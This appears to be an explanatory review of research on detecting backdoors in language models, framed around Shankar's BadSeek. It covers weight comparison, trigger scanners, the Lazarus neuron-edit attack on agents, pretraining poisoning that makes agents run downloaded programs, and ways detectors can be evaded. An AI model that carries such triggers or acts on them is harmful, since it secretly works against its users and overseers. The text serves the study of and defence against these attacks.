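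*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposed a check that takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. Software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at each training step in a signed log, and a random sample of steps is repeated. A developer who adds undeclared training therefore risks detection. On a model with two billion weights, this added at most 19% to the running time. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the log, so its guarantee is weaker than that of repeating every step. It also has to run during the original training, so it can't certify Qwen, R1 or any other model whose developer didn't keep such a log.

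## What research since 2025 says about Shankar's claims

Shankar listed possible ways to detect a backdoor under the heading "(Unlikely) Mitigations" but wrote that he could think of nothing very reliable. Researchers have since tried two of these methods, comparing weights and testing with prompts, on many backdoored models. They have also built attacks that could do more damage than his.

### Comparing weights with the base model

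Anyone who suspects BadSeek can download Qwen2.5-Coder and subtract one model's weights from the other's. Shankar plotted such a difference in his post to show how little a person could learn from it. He wrote that working out what had changed was very difficult and, as far as he knew, impossible. An attacker could also explain the difference by claiming to have slightly improved the model or quantized it (stored its weights less precisely to save memory).

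The second excuse, quantization, would not work for BadSeek, because quantizing a model normally changes weights throughout it, and BadSeek differs from Qwen only in the first layer. Subtracting Qwen's weights from BadSeek's therefore shows where Shankar intervened, but not what he did there.

To find out what fine-tuning has done, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, proposed a method called WeightWatch. Each layer of a model contains several matrices, which are tables of weights, and multiplies lists of numbers by them. Write a for one such list, W for a matrix in the base model, W′ for the same matrix after fine-tuning and ΔW for the difference W′ − W. Given the same input, the two matrices produce outputs that differ by

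W′a − Wa = ΔW a

In a model of BadSeek's size, ΔW can have tens of millions of entries. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites it as a sum of much simpler matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest. The difference in output then becomes

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each term takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. If fine-tuning has given the model a new behavior, the first few u directions are a good place to look for it.

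WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest u directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model runs, it measures how closely the hidden state lines up with each direction and flags any input that produces a value outside the range seen so far. False alarms become rarer as it processes more inputs. After 999 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most about 2 in 1,000, although watching many directions raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

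Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on 13 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used ordinary conversations to set the normal ranges, then sent harmful requests containing the trigger. WeightWatch flagged every triggered answer in nine models and between 44% and 99% in the other four. It never flagged more than 1.2% of ordinary inputs.

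BadSeek was not one of the 13. Its public base model helps, but WeightWatch did worse on models whose weights had all been retrained directly than on models altered with LoRA, and Shankar retrained his layer directly. The ordinary traffic used to set the ranges would matter more. WeightWatch caught only two thirds of triggered answers from one LoRA model, and Zhong and Raghunathan blamed the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations they had used to set the ranges. A company using BadSeek to write web pages would send the same system prompt with every request. If it set the ranges on its own traffic, WeightWatch would treat the triggered state as normal.

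Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to find out what developers had taught their models. They ran a million conversations through three popular models and selected those that produced the most extreme values. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the general-purpose relative of BadSeek's base model, these included conversations about Chinese political ideology and requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney requests also stood out in OLMo, whose training data is public, and the researchers traced this to one of its training datasets. So a weight difference is easier to interpret than Shankar thought. But this method requires a conversation that involves the hidden behaviour, and an ordinary collection is unlikely to contain one about sshh.io.

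One participant in a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street found a hidden trigger without such a conversation. The firm had planted triggers in several models and invited the public to find them. The small warm-up model was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The participant subtracted the original weights and decomposed the difference. A single direction dominated it, which suggested a very targeted change but did not reveal the behaviour. The participant then exaggerated the difference about fivefold and ran the model again, and it began to spell out the digits of the golden ratio in words. That pointed to mathematics, so the participant asked the unexaggerated model for the digits of pi, which set off the same response.

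The participant had not found the exact trigger, which was narrower, but had found enough to reject the model. The three main puzzle models were much larger, at 671 billion weights each. Comparing weights led the same participant to the hidden behaviour of one, a simulation of Conway's Game of Life, but did not reveal the hidden behaviour of the other two. Exaggerating the weight difference should be easy to try on BadSeek, since BadSeek and its base model are both small and public.

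An attacker who knows about WeightWatch can try to defeat it by shuffling the order of the numbers in the hidden state. Zhong and Raghunathan pointed out that this would make the subtraction meaningless, but that the suspiciously large difference would reveal the shuffling.

Shankar's other objection, that comparison requires a clean base model, has held up better. The group that trained a model may have published only the backdoored version. If DeepSeek had planted a backdoor in R1 from the start, users would have no clean R1 whose weights they could subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing a model's own weights instead of the difference between two models' weights. This detected triggers perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others.

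### Looking for the trigger

The other safeguard is to run a model on a very large number of prompts and search its answers for anything malicious. Shankar objected that an attacker can make the backdoor respond only to a specific system prompt. He added that a tester who found something suspicious would struggle to tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary mistake.

His first objection is weaker for a company that knows how it will use the model. If the company tests BadSeek with its own system prompt, and that prompt is one of the triggers, the test includes the trigger without anyone having to guess it. Hugging Face can't predict how people will use the models it hosts, so it needs a method that works without knowing the trigger.

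In February 2026, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues published a scanner for backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a backdoored model often reproduces the examples its attacker trained it on, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way and searches them for recurring fragments.

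The scanner then puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and checks the model's reaction for signs of a real trigger. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its next words become much more predictable. Finding part of the trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

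Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to detect because the output differs each time.

BadSeek fits the scanner's assumptions poorly. The researchers assumed that the attacker had used supervised fine-tuning, but Shankar used no example answers, so there is much less reason to expect BadSeek to recite anything. The scanner also removes system prompts from the collected outputs as boilerplate before it searches them, and BadSeek's triggers are system prompts. The scanner tries fragments of two, five or ten tokens, while most of Shankar's triggers are longer. It might still detect BadSeek, but its results on other models are poor evidence that it would.

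Memorisation may also be little help in finding a trigger that is a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Their sampling was simpler than that of Microsoft's scanner, so the result tests the scanner's premise but not its whole method.

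Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the investigator already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what triggers it. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. To find them, they searched for changes to the model's internal state that produced the bad behaviour, then interpreted those changes. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

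In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argued that a defender has to know the attacker's aim to find a backdoor. They wrote that a model contains countless conditional behaviours, and that answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" works much like a backdoor. A search for any behaviour with a trigger would therefore raise many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner relies on the opposite assumption, that planted triggers leave traces that ordinary instructions do not. The objection partly applies to BadSeek, because the model's later layers process the planted instruction much as they would a genuine one.

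Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers, knowing the attackers' aims. Two methods that search for text producing the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger, but found other text that worked equally well, because the crude training had made the models easy to mislead in general. A third method, which measured how much each candidate token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests, found the trigger 42% of the time.

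Most of these models seemed odd, even when their triggers stayed hidden. Their scores on a test of truthfulness were between 7.5 percentage points lower and 10 points higher than those of models fine-tuned on clean data. A defender might reject a model just for being odd, but Hughes and colleagues thought that a careful attacker would avoid such side effects, and that their own backdoors were too crude for anyone to deploy the models.

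In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found that even when older detectors had high accuracy on standard tests, their success depended heavily on how intensely the model had been trained on poisoned data. The attacker controls that intensity, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector will catch a backdoor trained at a different intensity.

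The largest study comes from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean data. Existing methods failed on most of the models, which the researchers said created "a false sense of security". They built a better detector based on how quickly a calculation settles, but still found attacks that evaded detection. The study covers deep learning models in general, and the failure rate may differ for language models.

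Shankar was therefore closer to the truth about testing than about weights. Some scanners can find a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response, but they do worst on triggers like BadSeek's, which is a whole system prompt and produces varied output.

### How practical the attacks have become

Shankar expected attacks of this kind to become more common, either through fine-tuning like his or through poisoned pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. In autumn 2026 researchers showed that both routes could make a model do more than add a tag to a web page. By then many people were using models as agents, which run commands on a computer and act on the results. A backdoored agent can harm its owner without anyone having to run code it has written.

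Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) presented Microsoft's Lazarus attack in *Lazare, veni foras*. The attack makes an agent issue a chosen command when a trigger appears. It changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units inside its layers, without retraining the rest of the model. The AI agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the central idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it.

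The researchers changed seven neurons in an 8-billion-weight model using 23 example sessions. The model then produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model was harder to attack. The rate was 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the backdoor. The unaltered Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of two altered versions completed 37. Each model attempted each task once, so the gap could easily be due to chance. One limitation of the backdoor's success rates is that Zeng and colleagues did not let triggered agents act freely. They measured whether the model would predict a harmless test command at the right point in a recorded session.

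Lazarus also let Microsoft test whether AI could read weights that people can't. Zeng and colleagues gave two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to examine each of 114 altered models and 103 clean ones, without an original for comparison. Astra identified 83 of the altered models and wrongly flagged one clean model, but it declined to give a verdict on the other 102 clean models. Opus 5.5 identified 64 altered models, judged 47 others to be clean, and wrongly flagged two clean models.

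A simpler detector, based on clues from such inspection and on the design of the attack, caught 32 of 35 altered models in a separate test and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. That false alarm rate of nearly 10% would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If one model in a thousand had been altered, the detector would flag about 97 clean models for every altered one on the site. The detector was also trained on other examples of Lazarus, which heavily alters a few neurons. BadSeek's changes look very different because they come from retraining a whole layer, so the results do not show that the detector could find BadSeek.

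Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as one that advanced AI agents can detect. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, was more cautious. He said that no scan could prove a model safe and that reliable detection required comparing the model with its original weights (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft now recommends this comparison, which Shankar had thought unlikely to help, and Shankar's caveat about the missing base model still applies.

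Poisoned pretraining data makes that caveat more serious, because even an honest developer may have no clean version of the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% supplied by a hypothetical attacker. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program from a chosen address.

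They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a folder path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear on that company's computers without any further action by the attacker. The figures are the share of test requests on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

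| Model size (weights) | Company name in a path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single request, though an attacker may need only one success. The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The attack also became stronger as the models grew. This suggests that the far larger models companies use may also be more vulnerable, but tests on three small sizes are limited evidence for that.

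Poisoning 0.1% of the data takes about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes when they reduced the share to one token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens in all. They assumed the poisoned documents would get into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would remove them.

These are all demonstrations by researchers. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. An attacker would also have to gain a way to change the weights, for example through a stolen account or access to the systems where a company stores its models, or persuade people to download an altered copy.

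### Chinese models in use

An argument about DeepSeek prompted BadSeek. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior in DeepSeek's R1 that looked a little like a trigger. The model wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. About 19% of its answers contained serious vulnerabilities when the requests included no such details, compared with about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

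CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had this effect unintentionally, because a model that learns to treat certain subjects as bad may do worse work when they come up. If so, the behaviour is not a backdoor, because nobody chose it, though a programmer in Tibet gets worse code either way. The dispute over the cause illustrates Shankar's point that a tester can find a suspicious pattern without being able to tell whether it is deliberate.

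In August 2026 the technology publication Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. After so much scrutiny, this is some evidence against the claim, made confidently by some readers of Shankar's post, that such backdoors already existed. But it is only weak evidence that no such model has one, because current methods are poor at finding triggers that depend on meaning.

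On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report, covered by The Record, in which they described the spread of Chinese open-weight models in American companies as a security risk. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the users and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models to replace them. Such a ban would exclude BadSeek because its base model came from Alibaba, but it would not exclude an American model that someone had altered in the same way.
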